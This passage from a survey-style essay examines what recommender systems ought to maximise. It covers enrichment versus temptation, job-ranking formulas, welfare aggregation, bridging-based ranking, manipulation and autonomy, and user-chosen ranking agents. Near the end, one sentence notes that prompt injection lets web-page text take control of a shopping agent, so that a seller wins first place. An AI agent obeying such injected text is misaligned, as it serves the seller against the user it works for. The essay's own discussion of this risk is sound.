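For each user, the paper gives every item an enrichment value, which is what she gets from it, and a temptation value, which is its immediate appeal. Both affect what she chooses and how she rates it, but the model assumes enrichment counts for more in ratings, since people usually think more when they rate something. If a user often picks a type of video and then rates it poorly, the model infers that it is tempting but not enriching.

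The system then recommends the item with the highest expected enrichment, taking into account what the user might do instead:

expected enrichment = chance she picks the item × its enrichment + chance she does not × enrichment of the outside option

In a made-up example, a demanding documentary is worth 10 to a viewer, who has a 10% chance of picking it if it is recommended. A popular science show is worth 6 and has a 60% chance. If she doesn't pick the recommended video, she does something worth 2. Recommending the documentary then has an expected value of 2.8, and recommending the science show has an expected value of 4.4. Recommending a cat video worth 1, which she has a 90% chance of picking, has an expected value of 1.1, less than the 2 she would get with no recommendation.

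If she would otherwise revise for an exam, worth 8, and the chances stay the same, the documentary gives 8.2 and the science show only 6.8. The documentary is now the better recommendation mainly because she will probably ignore it and go on revising. The system therefore has to know something about her life outside the platform. Anwar and colleagues suggest using short surveys to learn this.

In their simulations, this method beat recommenders based on clicks, ratings, temptation or enrichment alone. When the alternatives outside the platform were tempting but poor, even ranking by clicks produced more enrichment than ranking by enrichment, because it kept users away from something worse. The researchers also ran a test with real film ratings from MovieLens, but they had to simulate the clicks and assumed that temptation did not affect the ratings. Users in that test behaved according to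 the model, so the method's success doesn't show that it would work on real viewers.

A recommender can also make no suggestion. In *Towards welfare-oriented recommendations in activity-travel behavior*, Uğurel and Yabe (2026) study suggestions of places to go, where a bad suggestion wastes a journey. They define regret as the difference in value between the suggested place and the best one the user could have chosen, after subtracting travel costs. Their system withholds any suggestion whose expected regret exceeds a set limit.

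The researchers tested the regret rule on 250 simulated travellers. The average value of a leisure trip was 0.052 without a recommender, 0.089 with a standard one and 0.242 with the regret rule. The rule reduced the share of travellers who ended up worse off than without a recommender from 39.7% to 31.3%. It made no suggestion on 45% of occasions, compared with 33% for the standard system. Stricter limits worked less well because they also blocked many good suggestions. The researchers knew the travellers' preferences because they had specified them, but a real platform would have to estimate regret from surveys and behaviour, with the difficulties already described.

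### How far to trust reflection

People may answer surveys as the person they would like to be. They may be trying to impress themselves, in addition to feeling the pull towards socially approved answers that Stray and colleagues describe. This is hard to detect, as the example of *Lawrence of Arabia* shows. Anwar and colleagues treat it as a case of an enriching film losing to easier entertainment. A defender of revealed preference could reply that the researcher never much wanted to spend an evening on a four-hour film. But the researcher did eventually watch it on a 15-hour flight, so the wish to see it was probably at least partly sincere.

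The enrichment model can't settle such cases because it accounts for temptation distorting ratings but has no term for idealisation. A rating given to look cultured would therefore count as evidence of enrichment. One safeguard is to ask people about particular items after they have watched them, when they have an experience to report and their answers are less likely to reflect good intentions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute also recommends checking a platform's estimates against independent surveys of whether users regret their time there or feel they have lost control.

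Few people answer surveys, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan argue that a small sample can be enough if it shows how behaviour relates to preference in different groups. If 50-year-old pantry owners regret eating more than a handful of chips a week and teenage athletes don't, the pantry can apply this to people who weren't surveyed. This works only if those who answer resemble those who don't. It may also fail an individual who differs from her group, such as a 50-year-old who eats more than that without regret.

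It is harder to say how much reflection should count, and with what information. After ten seconds' thought, a viewer might still want the dating show. After hearing how tired she will be tomorrow, she might prefer to sleep, and after a year of film classes she might want neither. In *Facts and Values* (1986), the philosopher Peter Railton proposed that a person's good is what she would want her actual self to want if she were fully and vividly informed and made no errors of reasoning. On this account, what the viewer would want after a year of film classes doesn't settle what is good for her now, because her better-informed self has to advise the person who hasn't taken them. But no platform can consult that better-informed self, and a company that claims to know what she would advise could use the claim to justify almost any ranking.

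Kleinberg and Mullainathan adopt a more modest standard, namely what people would choose if they chose more deliberately and consciously. They accept that nobody can measure "true preferences" but argue that imperfect estimates are still useful. For example, search engines give better results when they correct for people's tendency to click on whatever is at the top, even though the correction reveals only a little of what searchers want. A recommender could likewise treat a click on a tempting item as weak evidence of what the user wants, without determining what they would want after unlimited thought.

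This reply works best where most reasonable amounts of reflection would lead to the same answer, as with a user who regrets her scrolling that evening, the next morning and a month later. Where the answers differ, a designer has to choose between them, and cannot do so from behavioural data alone, however much there is. If the feed has shaped the tastes a user relies on when she reflects, even a stable answer may not settle what is good for her.

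The standard need not favour worthy content over fun. Quick, automatic choices are often good ones, and someone who reflects may decide that she wants some easy entertainment. The owner of the smart pantry, for example, still wanted a few small bags of tortilla chips on reflection.

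## The view that well-being and effects on others count whatever users prefer

The considered-preference view still makes each user the judge of her own good, and it considers nobody but her. A third view objects to both limits. It combines two claims:

- A person's good is not settled by what she prefers, even on reflection. Health, sleep, knowledge and relationships make her life better whether or not she wants them.
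- Rankings affect people other than the user, so a system that satisfies each user separately may still be bad overall.

A person can hold either claim without the other. An economist who fully trusts people's choices can object to a feed that spreads false rumours about a shopkeeper who never uses it. Someone who thinks sleep is good for everyone may care only about the user's own sleep.

### Goods that do not depend on being wanted

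In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit called the claim about well-being the objective list theory. Suppose a man knows what research has found about sleep, thinks it over calmly, and still prefers five hours a night and a longer evening on his phone. On the considered-preference view, this routine is good for him. On an objective list theory, the lost sleep makes him worse off in one respect, though the fun may outweigh it. Defenders point out that people usually want to be healthy because they think health is good for them. It would be odd to say health is good for them only because they want it.

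Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* makes the well-known objection that if something has no appeal for a person even when she is fully informed and thinking clearly, it is hard to see how it could be part of her good rather than someone else's idea of it. Some philosophers therefore hold that the items on the list benefit a person only if she also enjoys or values them.

These goods are also hard to measure. The 2022 synthesis by Stray and colleagues reports little agreement on how to define well-being. Governments used to rely on objective indicators such as employment and crime. Many now add subjective well-being, which researchers measure by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "The conditions of my life are excellent". These answers differ from preferences about a feed, since a user can love her feed and still report that her life is going badly. Well-being can also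 take months or years to change, much longer than the period a myopic recommender optimises for.

### Jobs, where the outcome after the click can be measured

Clicking on a job advertisement does little for a person unless she applies and is hired, and public employment services record both applications and hires. In *A Job I Like or a Job I Can Get*, Bied, Caillou and colleagues (2026) used such records from France Travail, the French service, to study what a job recommender should maximise.

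In one model, a job seeker comes across vacancies one at a time. Applying takes effort and rejection hurts, so she applies only if the job is good enough to justify the risk. The lower her chance of being hired, the better the job has to be.

A ranking by preference alone fills her list with jobs she won't get, while a ranking by hiring chance alone fills it with jobs she doesn't want. Ranking by predicted applications also falls short, because an application shows that she thought the job worth trying for, but not how much she would gain from it. The best ranking in the model multiplies three quantities:

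score = chance of being hired if she applies × chance that she applies × average gain from being hired when she does apply

The gain is measured against continuing to search, after allowing for the costs of applying. With a standard assumption about how tastes vary, the last two factors reduce to a function of the chance that she applies, a:

score = chance of being hired if she applies × −ln(1 − a)

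A recommender can therefore calculate the score, up to a constant, from predictions of applications and hires. Here are three vacancies with invented figures:

| Vacancy | Chance that she applies | Chance of being hired if she applies | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dream job | 60% | 2% | 0.018 |
| Decent job | 30% | 20% | 0.071 |
| Job she would dislike | 2% | 50% | 0.010 |

Preference alone puts the dream job first and hiring chance alone puts the disliked job first, but the combined rule chooses the decent job.

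Ranking jobs by expected hires would also favour the decent job here, and it usually gives results close to the combined rule when applications are rare. The two can differ when applications are common. Suppose she has a 90% chance of applying for one job and a 10% chance of success if she applies, while for another job the chances are 50% and 20%. The first job yields fewer expected hires (0.09 against 0.10) but has the higher combined score (0.23 against 0.14), because her eagerness to apply implies a larger gain.

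Bied and colleagues ran two field experiments in the Auvergne-Rhône-Alpes region. In March 2022, 18,947 job seekers each received ten recommendations from one of five algorithms, chosen at random. One algorithm ranked vacancies by their fit with the person's stated search criteria, such as occupation, skills and location. Another ranked them by a hiring score from a neural network trained on past hires, and the other three combined these two rankings. The vacancy with the best hiring score came, on average, 2,027th by search criteria. The best combination kept the top half of a pool of vacancies by hiring score and then sorted them by search criteria. It received the highest ratings from job seekers and about 15% more clicks than search criteria alone.

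The second experiment, in June 2023, compared six algorithms on 30,973 job seekers. One new algorithm predicted applications. Another, Vadore.2, predicted hires but also took search criteria and predicted applications into account. Both drew roughly twice as many applications as the ranking by search criteria.

Hires were too rare to show clearly which algorithm was best. The first experiment produced three, and the second gave only weak evidence that one mixture led to more hires than search criteria alone. The researchers therefore used the data on applications and hires to estimate the combined score of each recommended vacancy. By this measure, Vadore.2 came close to the best possible ranking, and the application-based algorithm did only slightly worse. That result depends on the model's assumptions about why people apply, and the researchers used the same model to help design Vadore.2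 and to evaluate it.

The experiments support judging recommendations by what happens after the click, but not by an objective list of what is good for people, because the value of a job in the model is still its value to the job seeker. A designer with an objective list might also count the risk of injury, for example, even if applicants ignored it.

### A campaign to reduce late-night use

In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms ran an experiment for about a week in which it tried to promote sleep, one of the goods on the list. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers that it was late and time for bed. For a random 10% of users, the platform raised the scores of these videos between 1 and 5 a.m. until one had appeared in the user's feed. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analyse the experiment in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

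The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others. Late-night use was 14.75% higher in the group with the boosted reminders, and total use was 2.18% higher. Eight weeks after the campaign, late-night use was still 3.6% higher.

Luo and colleagues think the recommender learned from the campaign. It had rarely shown celebrity videos to some users who would have enjoyed them, so it had little evidence of their interest. When these users watched the reminders, it gained that evidence and adjusted their feeds. Games and anime took up a larger share of recommendations in the following weeks, and books a smaller one. The categories that gained most were generally those that had often appeared alongside celebrity content before the campaign. This evidence is indirect, and the researchers can't fully rule out that the celebrities made people fonder of the app.

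If the researchers' explanation is right, the campaign backfired because the platform added a well-meant video without changing what the ranking maximised, so users' reactions to the video became training data for a system built to increase engagement. A defender of revealed preference could call the result a success, since people found more that they wanted to watch. Someone who counts sleep as a good would suspect harm, although the researchers measured neither sleep nor well-being. Counting only how many people saw a reminder would not have revealed the problem.

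### Adding up the interests of different people

Counting effects on others requires a way to combine gains and losses across people. Economists use a social welfare function, a rule that combines the welfare of everyone affected into one number for comparing outcomes.

Suppose three neighbours use a local app. Ranking A puts heated arguments at the top of everyone's feed, and ranking B puts practical news there. Ana and Ben enjoy the arguments, but Carla is often attacked in them. The table gives each person's welfare on an invented scale from 0 to 10.

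| | Ana | Ben | Carla | Sum | Welfare of the worst-off |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 9 | 8 | 1 | 18 | 1 |
| Ranking B | 6 | 5 | 5 | 16 | 5 |

Maximising the sum of the scores leads to A, while maximising the welfare of the worst-off person leads to B. Intermediate rules include adding the square roots of the scores, so that a gain counts for more when it goes to someone who has little. Under that rule, B comes out slightly ahead, by 6.92 to 6.83. Personalising Carla's own feed would not help her much, because the harm comes from what her neighbours read and post.

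All these rules assume that a utility of 5 means the same for every user. Consumer surplus uses dollars as the common scale, which favours rich users. An extra dollar usually matters less to them, so they will pay more for the same gain in utility.

The result also depends on whose welfare is counted. Stray and colleagues identify users, content producers, platforms and non-users as having a stake in a recommender. Musicians and sellers need enough exposure to make a platform worth using. Residents of a quiet village may suffer if a travel app sends crowds there, and citizens may suffer if false health claims lead their neighbours to refuse a vaccine. Suppose people arguing on the local app also spread rumours about a shopkeeper who doesn't use it, and her welfare is 1 under ranking A and 4 under B. Including her brings the totals to 19 for A and 20 for B, so the sum now favours B as well.

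Job recommendations also affect others. The rule that Bied and colleagues propose ranks vacancies separately for each person. If it sends hundreds of people to the same vacancy, each one's chance of being hired falls. Their analysis leaves out this congestion, as well as employers' interests. A system could reduce congestion by choosing everyone's recommendations together and limiting how often it shows each vacancy.

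### Ranking for agreement across groups

Bridging-based ranking is an attempt to include an effect on others in the ranking formula. It favours content that people from opposing groups approve of. Suppose 80% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans approve of one post, while 45% of Democrats and 40% of Republicans approve of another. If the two parties are the same size, the first post has the higher average approval, 45% against 42.5%. A bridging rule that scores each post by its approval in the less favourable group would rank the second post higher, by 40% to 10%. This resembles the worst-off rule but uses groups' approval instead of people's welfare.

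Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, tested bridging and related ideas on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 American presidential election. A browser extension altered the feeds of volunteers for up to six months. The researchers randomly assigned 9,386 people to a control group or to one of five algorithms:

- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments whose language showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning.
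- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones that contradicted stereotypes of Democrats and Republicans.
- Diverse Approval replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both average Democrats and average Republicans would find valuable.
- Add News inserted stories from 95 credible news sources of varied political leanings.

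Only Diverse Approval was designed around approval across parties, and even there a model predicted the approval.

The main outcome was affective polarisation, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the other one. Across all five algorithms, it fell by 0.03 standard deviations, or 1.5 points on a 100-point scale of warmth. That is about as much as it grows in two and a half years on the long-term American trend. "Add News" and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" each reduced polarisation by just over 0.04 standard deviations, and both effects were statistically significant. The effect of "Diverse Approval" was in the same direction but not significant on its own.

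| Outcome, all five algorithms together | Change compared with the control group |
|---|---|
| Affective polarisation | −0.03 standard deviations |
| Time on Facebook | −0.37 minutes a day |
| Time on Reddit | −0.20 minutes a day |
| Time on X | +0.32 minutes a day |
| Index of experiences on the platforms | −0.04 standard deviations |
| Well-being | no significant change |

The experience index fell because participants reported worse experiences, mainly with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge team's own account, *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, suggests that more news about the other side may be depressing, or that the algorithms needed more testing with users. The well-being questions covered how often people felt cheerful, calm and rested, among other things. Only 3,739 people completed the final survey, so the experiment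 could have missed a small effect on well-being.

The benefit to society is also uncertain. Participants felt warmer towards the other party but cooler towards their own, and both changes count as improvement on the index. Generalised trust in other people rose by 1.7 points out of 100, but the researchers found no significant change in empathy between the parties, support for partisan violence or knowledge of the news. Stray and colleagues expect the effects would be larger if a platform adopted such algorithms, because the extension could not change feeds on phones and because less polarised users and creators might post less divisive material. An experiment on scattered individuals can't test that expectation.

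A designer acting on these results would have to decide how much worse an experience users should accept for a small fall in polarisation. The experiment estimates both effects, but how to weigh one against the other is a value judgement.

### Who may decide what is good for people

When defenders of revealed preference object to paternalism, their objection applies much more to the claim about well-being than to the claim about effects on others. In *On Liberty* (1859), John Stuart Mill argued that society may force a person to act against his will only to prevent harm to others, never merely for his own good. Reordering a feed is much milder than force, but Mill's distinction is still useful here. Demoting a false rumour about the shopkeeper protects her from other people's choices, whereas demoting dating shows for viewers' own benefit overrides theirs.

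Paternalism is easiest to defend where the harm is serious and illness affects the person's judgement. The diet videos in Stray and colleagues' synthesis are a hard case when a user with an eating disorder wants to see them. If research shows that the videos make her condition worse, a platform may have good reason to withhold them, and perhaps a duty to. But it would first have to infer her illness from her data, which she may regard as a violation of her privacy. It would also sometimes mistakenly withhold the videos from people without a disorder who had good reason to watch them.

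The synthesis's more general reply to critics is that designers can't avoid choosing values. A ranking has to maximise something, and a rule against false or harmful content doesn't determine how to order the remaining items. That is true, but it doesn't make every objective equally acceptable. A user can correct a system that follows her stated wishes by changing what she asks for, which wouldn't work with a system designed to overrule her.

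Another reply is to involve the people affected, through surveys, interviews, participatory design or deliberation. The synthesis shows how hard this is to do well. It combined existing lists of values, added others, and had about 40 members of the Partnership on AI rate them and discuss them at a workshop. It does not present the result as universal. Experts from companies, universities and charities are a poor substitute for the billions of people who use these systems, and a worse one for the non-users affected by them.

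An objective list can also include autonomy, as the list in the synthesis does with control and agency. Overriding a user's choice then takes away something the list counts as good, so a designer needs a benefit large enough to justify it. How large the benefit must be is again a matter of judgement, and it matters who makes that judgement. A public employment service at least answers to a government that voters can remove, whereas a private platform answers mainly to its owners.

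Bridging also raises a political objection. A ranking that rewards approval from both sides can demote a justified complaint because one side doesn't want to hear it. In the American South of 1960, a post demanding equal rights for Black citizens would have won little approval from most white readers. Stray and colleagues say their experiment aimed to make conflict constructive, not to eliminate it. But someone still has to decide which conflicts are constructive, and a measure of warmth between parties can't distinguish prejudice from well-founded anger.

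Members of the Prosocial Ranking Challenge team are now building open-source tools that would let users of Bluesky, a social network, choose feeds of this kind. Making the feeds optional largely removes the objection that they are paternalistic. It does less for people like Carla, since the neighbours who attack her are probably the least likely to choose a bridging feed.

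## The view that the choice must remain the user's own

On a fourth view, a platform can wrong its users by taking a decision that is theirs, even if they benefit. Suppose the Chinese video platform that promoted celebrity bedtime reminders had instead secretly made every feed slightly duller after midnight. Users would have grown bored, gone to bed earlier and felt better the next day without knowing why. Someone who counts sleep as a good would approve, and many of the users might too if asked, but on this view the platform would still have wronged them because the decision was theirs to make.

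On this view, a recommender should put users' control over their choices ahead of their total welfare. The view rests on the value of autonomy, which means making choices based on reasons and desires one accepts as one's own. A dull feed would therefore be unobjectionable if it were a setting that users could switch on themselves.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Online Manipulation*, describe a similar case among friends. A woman who loves martinis has planned an evening of drinking, although she agrees that she shouldn't. Her friends know that she worries about her weight, so they share articles about the calories in alcohol where she will see them. She reads the articles and stays sober. She has made the better decision by her own standards, but her friends chose the reason that moved her and hid their part in it. If she found out, she would feel manipulated. Friends who openly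 put martinis in front of her might lead her to a worse decision without manipulating her, because she could see what they were doing.

A defender of this view can argue that the first group wronged her even though she was better off and need never find out. The defender can compare it to reading someone's diary, which wrongs the writer even if the reader keeps the secret and nothing comes of it. A sum of welfare would not include that wrong. Other considerations may outweigh it, however. Susser and colleagues accept that someone might be right to manipulate a kidnapper to save the victim, but they still count the manipulation as a harm.

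### Feeling free is not enough

A ranking can steer a user's choice without her noticing, whereas a person who hands over her wallet at gunpoint knows why she did it. Because a choice steered in this hidden way feels as free as any other, a user's feeling that she chose freely is no evidence that nobody steered her.

Users' feelings about settings are also unreliable, so a survey asking whether they feel in control can't establish whether they are. Research that Stray and colleagues review suggests that placebo controls, which change nothing, can make users more satisfied, and that users may overlook even large effects of controls that work.

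The feeling still matters in its own right. *Large Language Models … Should Be Used to Enhance the Digital Public Sphere* points out that people who think algorithms direct everyone else's attention may attribute an opponent's sincere disagreement to manipulation (Lazar, Thorburn and colleagues, 2024).

### What autonomy requires

Philosophers disagree about what autonomy requires beyond the feeling of it, and they would disagree about whether the shopper in this example chose autonomously. She needs a kettle, so she opens a shopping app, buys the one at the top of her recommendations and is delighted with it. The seller paid for that position, but the app shows no notice of the payment.

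Some accounts of autonomy require only that a person endorse her own motives, as Frankfurt's contented addict does. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) applies this idea to recommenders, using "meta-preference" for something close to Frankfurt's second-order desire. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them, so he might welcome a recommender that changed his taste. The kettle buyer passes this test, since she wanted a kettle and was content to want one. A stricter version requires that she would still endorse her choice after learning how it came about. Under that version, the same treatment could respect one shopper's autonomy and violate another's, because one might not mind the payment while the other might be furious about it.

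Another requirement is an adequate range of options. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), the philosopher Joseph Raz imagines a man stuck in a pit with enough food to live on. He can decide when to eat and whether to scratch his ear, but nothing that matters. The kettle buyer can scroll to plenty of other kettles, so she passes this test as well, unless paid placements fill every screen she is likely to look at. Raz also requires independence from other people's manipulation, so his full account is harder to satisfy.

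Susser and colleagues concentrate on that independence. They define manipulation as intentionally hidden influence on another person's decisions. The kettle buyer reasonably assumes that the first kettle suits her best, and the shop profits from that assumption. The case closely resembles their example of native advertising, which imitates the articles or posts around it. On this account the shop has wronged her, however good the kettle is. If she ignored the ranking and chose that kettle for its price, the shop used a manipulative practice but did not manipulate her. A clear "sponsored" label would largely remove the objection.

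A label would not satisfy those who define freedom as the absence of another's unchecked power. Philip Pettit argues in *Republicanism* (1997) that a slave with a kindly master is unfree even if the master never interferes, because he could interfere at any time. The shop can likewise reorder the buyer's options at will and owes her no explanation. A promise never to sell the top place would not help much, since the shop could drop it tomorrow. She needs something that constrains the shop, such as rivals she can easily switch to or rules that a regulator enforces. Many other shops sell kettles, so this one has little power over her. A social network where all her friends post has far more. Lazar and colleagues warn that a handful of owners can intervene arbitrarily in what billions of people see.

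Competition alone isn't sufficient either. With ten rival shops, there might be no shop that has power over the buyer, but if all ten secretly sold the top place, each would still mislead her. Someone who cares about autonomy therefore has reason to want both the label and competition.

### Persuasion, nudges and manipulation

Susser and colleagues distinguish kinds of influence using the example of a car dealership manager who wants her sales staff to work late. If she argues that summer evenings bring more customers and more commission, or offers overtime pay, she is persuading them, because they can weigh the reason or the offer and refuse. If she threatens to sack anyone who goes home, she is coercing them, because she has left them only one acceptable option. If she makes the same threat without the power to carry it out, she is manipulating them through deception. But manipulation doesn't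 require a lie, as the accurate articles about calories show.

In *Nudge* (2008), Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of how a choice is presented that predictably changes behaviour without forbidding any option or significantly changing economic incentives. Their best-known example is a cafeteria that puts fruit in front of the chocolate cake. Every customer sees the same display, and most could guess its purpose.

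In *‘Hypernudge’* (2017), the legal scholar Karen Yeung uses the term for nudges that software personalises and continually updates. She contrasts a speed hump, which slows all drivers alike, including those in ambulances, with Google Maps. If a driver ignores its suggested route, Google Maps works out a new one from her position and the traffic. A hypernudge adapts to the individual's behaviour and to patterns across the whole population. It also sends data to the company, which can use them for other purposes. A single change at Facebook can also affect millions at once.

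Susser and colleagues treat hypernudges as inherently hidden and aimed at individual weaknesses. Yeung's own example of a rerouted driver suggests that personalisation alone does not make a nudge manipulative. The driver chose the destination and knows roughly why the route changed. The same technique would become manipulative if the company secretly sent hungry drivers past restaurants that had paid for the traffic.

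Knowledge of a person's weak moments makes this worse. In 2017 an Australian newspaper reported on a leaked Facebook document about how advertisers could target teenagers as young as 14 when they felt "stressed" or "useless". Facebook called the report misleading and denied that the features it described were for targeting advertisements. Susser and colleagues consider the practice clearly manipulative if it took place as reported.

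Not everyone agrees that manipulation has to be hidden. Sunstein defines it as influence that doesn't sufficiently engage a person's capacity for reflection, and he doubts that anyone can say how much an influencer must reveal. He asks whether a government that puts frightening pictures on cigarette packets must also explain the psychology behind them. Susser and colleagues reply that smokers can roughly guess why the pictures are there. They say the influence would be hidden if the alcohol lobby had bribed officials to print the pictures so that smokers would switch to drinking.

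Ashton and Franklin also think a person can be manipulated while knowing exactly how the manipulation works. A viewer may know that autoplay is there to keep her watching and still be watching at two in the morning. Under the hidden-influence definition, either she could resist and gave in to a bad reason, or she couldn't and the platform coerced her. Neither describes her very well, because she is half asleep and hardly deciding anything. Sunstein's definition fits her better. A campaign against hidden influence would therefore leave much compulsive use unaddressed.

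### The objection that something has to come first

A cafeteria has to put some dish at the front, and a feed has to start with some post. Even an alphabetical list favours companies whose names begin with A. The critic says that if every display influences people, it makes no sense to complain about influence, and the designer may as well choose the most beneficial order.

Autonomy does not require freedom from influence, however. Raz calls an autonomous person "part author" of her life, and Susser and colleagues take this to mean that she acts on her own reasons while knowing that other people and circumstances have shaped her. Losing an option does not always wrong someone either. Yeung cites a customer who takes the last seat at a bar, so that the next one has to stand. The complaint about the kettle concerns the shop's reason for listing products in that order and the fact that it hid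 that reason. An alphabetical list would also affect what the shopper chooses, but the shop would not have adopted it to exploit the shopper's trust.

One test is whether the designer could explain the order openly. Yeung imagines a sign at the cafeteria entrance saying that healthier dishes are placed more prominently to help customers choose them. She thinks this may remove the objection, particularly if people can eat elsewhere. The sign may also weaken the nudge. The philosopher Luc Bovens, whom she quotes, says that such techniques "work best in the dark". A designer who expects an order to stop working once users understand it has good reason to think it depends on their ignorance.

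A clause in the terms of service doesn't pass this test. Yeung cites an estimate that reading every privacy policy a person accepts would take 244 hours a year. Facebook relied on its terms when it altered the emotional content of nearly 700,000 people's feeds for an experiment published in 2014, although none of them could have expected it. Yeung argues that agreeing to the use of one's data is different from agreeing to be deceived. She considers a notice stating outright that the feed favours Facebook's preferred election candidates. Users who read it and stayed might have consented, but few would read it. Susser and colleagues would tolerate less hidden influence over votes than over purchases, because democratic institutions depend on citizens making up their own minds.

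### Sugden's case for wider opportunities

If the designer should not simply choose the most beneficial order, institutions need another standard. In *The Opportunity Criterion*, the economist Robert Sugden (2004) proposes judging them by the opportunities they give people. He was responding to evidence that people's choices often don't fit any consistent set of preferences. In response to such evidence, many economists try to work out what a person would choose if she made no mistakes. In *A response to six comments on The Community of Advantage*, a defence of his 2018 book, Sugden objects that this assumes an "inner rational agent" for which psychology provides no basis. He also places opportunity before welfare and its ingredients, such as health.

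His criterion is that whenever a person faces a choice, she should be able to satisfy whatever preferences she then wants to act on. In *Opportunity and Preference Learning* he compares the consumer to a sovereign, who gives orders and does not ask an adviser to weigh her wishes. Competitive markets do well by this standard because sellers profit from supplying whatever buyers will pay for, whether the buyers' reasons are good, bad or non-existent. In his 2004 model, rational traders compete to make money from inconsistent consumers, and the resulting economy still meets the criterion.

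Sugden does not treat choices as evidence of welfare, so he doesn't have to settle what is good for the viewer who set an alarm and then started another episode at midnight. He would leave her free to go to bed or keep watching, and would regard either decision as her own. In his view, a person who accepts her future preferences in advance is only delegating decisions to herself.

Sugden writes about markets and public policy, and his criterion needs some adjustment to fit a recommender. Read literally, it implies that even a terrible ranking leaves a user's opportunities intact, because she can still search for the items at the bottom. But Yeung observes that searchers rarely look beyond the first page or two of results, even though they are free in theory to read hundreds of thousands. A useful version of the criterion would account for the effort of finding an option and would include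 the ranking itself among the things a user should be able to choose. *Taking psychology seriously*, a critique based on a psychological theory of motivation, describes Sugden's criterion as a step in the right direction that still draws too little on psychology.

### Ways to let users choose the ranking

The smallest reform is to add settings inside a service. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender should show users what it has inferred about them and let them correct it. Someone whose history suggests a love of 1970s musicals could reply that it was a passing mood. Ashton and Franklin would also have the system ask permission before recommending something likely to change a user's tastes, much as film classifications warn viewers. They admit that a recommender might get round the request for permission by first changing people's meta-preferences, meaning their preferences about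 what to prefer. Settings also do little to check the company's power, because the company decides which ones exist and can remove them.

With independent ranking services, often called middleware, a platform would still host posts, but each user would choose an outside organisation, such as a newspaper, university or church, to rank them. The political scientist Francis Fukuyama made the case for these services in *Making the Internet Safe for Democracy* (2021). Lazar and colleagues report that the idea has largely stalled, apart from the custom feeds on Bluesky. Conventional ranking depends on records of users' behaviour, which platforms refuse to share, citing competition and data-protection law.

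AI agents that filter for the user, which *Frontier AI Ethics* (2024) calls "Attention Guardians", may avoid this obstacle. A language model can read a post and judge whether it fits what a user has asked for, without knowing how millions of other people reacted to it. Lazar and colleagues propose an agent that keeps an editable description of the user's preferences and values and a record of what she has already seen. The agent would gather items from several sites, rank them and answer questions about its choices. Lazar and colleagues acknowledge that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached a result, so a user could still be mistaken about why she is seeing something.

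Users may be able to shape their recommendations without the platform's help. *AgentRecommender* (2026) develops an earlier proposal by Sato for recommenders that users build themselves from the recommendations a platform already makes. A reader whose news feed leans towards one party could use one to balance it. Earlier versions needed labels for each article, such as the party it favoured, but the new method uses AI agents to avoid this requirement.

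*A Position Paper on Recommender Systems in the Era of Autonomous Agents* (2026) describes a shopping agent that collects products from several platforms and ranks them itself. The kettle buyer could ask for the quietest model under £40. A seller would then gain much less by paying one shop for its top place. But if the agent's maker took commission from sellers, their payments would again influence what she was shown, which might now be one kettle instead of a list. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, therefore distinguish agents that serve only the user from agents that platform companies control. They expect platform-controlled agents to be the default, and fear that these would increase surveillance and let platforms take a larger cut of each transaction.

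The remaining proposal is to make it easier for users to leave. A user who can take her history and contacts to another provider has some protection even if she stays, because the company has to consider that she might leave. The strength of that protection depends on what the law lets her take and whether a rival can use it.

### The costs of choosing

All of this requires effort from people who may only want to watch a few videos. Most leave their settings alone, and Lazar and colleagues concede that there is "no easy solution" to the burden their agents would impose. They criticise chronological feeds for the same reason, because users must do all the sorting themselves.

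Sugden is less worried about people having too much choice. A well-known experiment found that shoppers who could taste 24 jams were less likely to buy one than shoppers offered six. He notes that later research has not replicated this result and that Amazon thrives on an enormous range. But Amazon is an awkward example, because few people could use its range without a system to sort it.

A better reply is that choosing a ranking can replace many smaller choices, just as a person picks a newspaper once and lets its editors choose the front page. Those who never choose may also benefit, because a company that fears losing its more attentive customers has to treat everyone reasonably well. This protection weakens if the company can tell who will never leave and give those people a worse ranking.

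Letting users choose a ranking service could also recreate the original problem. Someone faced with 500 services would need an ordered list of them, and whoever set the order would have some of the power the reform was meant to remove. In practice people can ask friends or read reviews, and a regulator could require a random order on the first screen. People would also choose a service rarely enough for the choice to deserve some thought, unlike the hundreds of choices a feed makes in an evening. Still, Lazar and colleagues recognise that a single popular agent that handled news, shopping and messages could gain more power over its users than any feed has now. They also warn of prompt injection, in which text on a web page takes control of an agent. A kettle seller could use it to get first place without paying anyone.

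Sugden's criterion is at its weakest when people want help in resisting the options they already have. A market that sells a viewer an app to lock her feed at eleven will also sell her a way round the lock. In Sugden's formal analysis, the opportunity to restrict one's own future choices has no value. Christian Schubert, the critic he answers in *Opportunity and Preference Learning*, argues that many people reasonably want such restrictions. Sugden accepts that some do, for instance to resist addictive products, and that his criterion may need amending for them, but he regards these cases as exceptional.

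They may be more common among people who scroll at night than among people doing their weekly shopping. A ranking service could offer a lock that takes a day to undo. The lock would bind only viewers who chose it, and it would stop working if they opened another app. To prevent that, a government would have to restrict what other companies may offer them, which would also restrict viewers who never asked for it.

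## Does engagement show what users value?

If people's choices are a good guide to their welfare, a ranking built on engagement should show them roughly what they want. Researchers have tested this by asking people about the posts a ranking picked for them, and by offering them money to change their behaviour.

### Asking Twitter users about their feeds

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared two feeds for each of 806 American Twitter users over two weeks in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking had chosen for the user, and the researchers collected the ten newest posts from accounts the user followed. Participants then saw both sets mixed in random order and said, for each post, whether they wanted to see posts like it.

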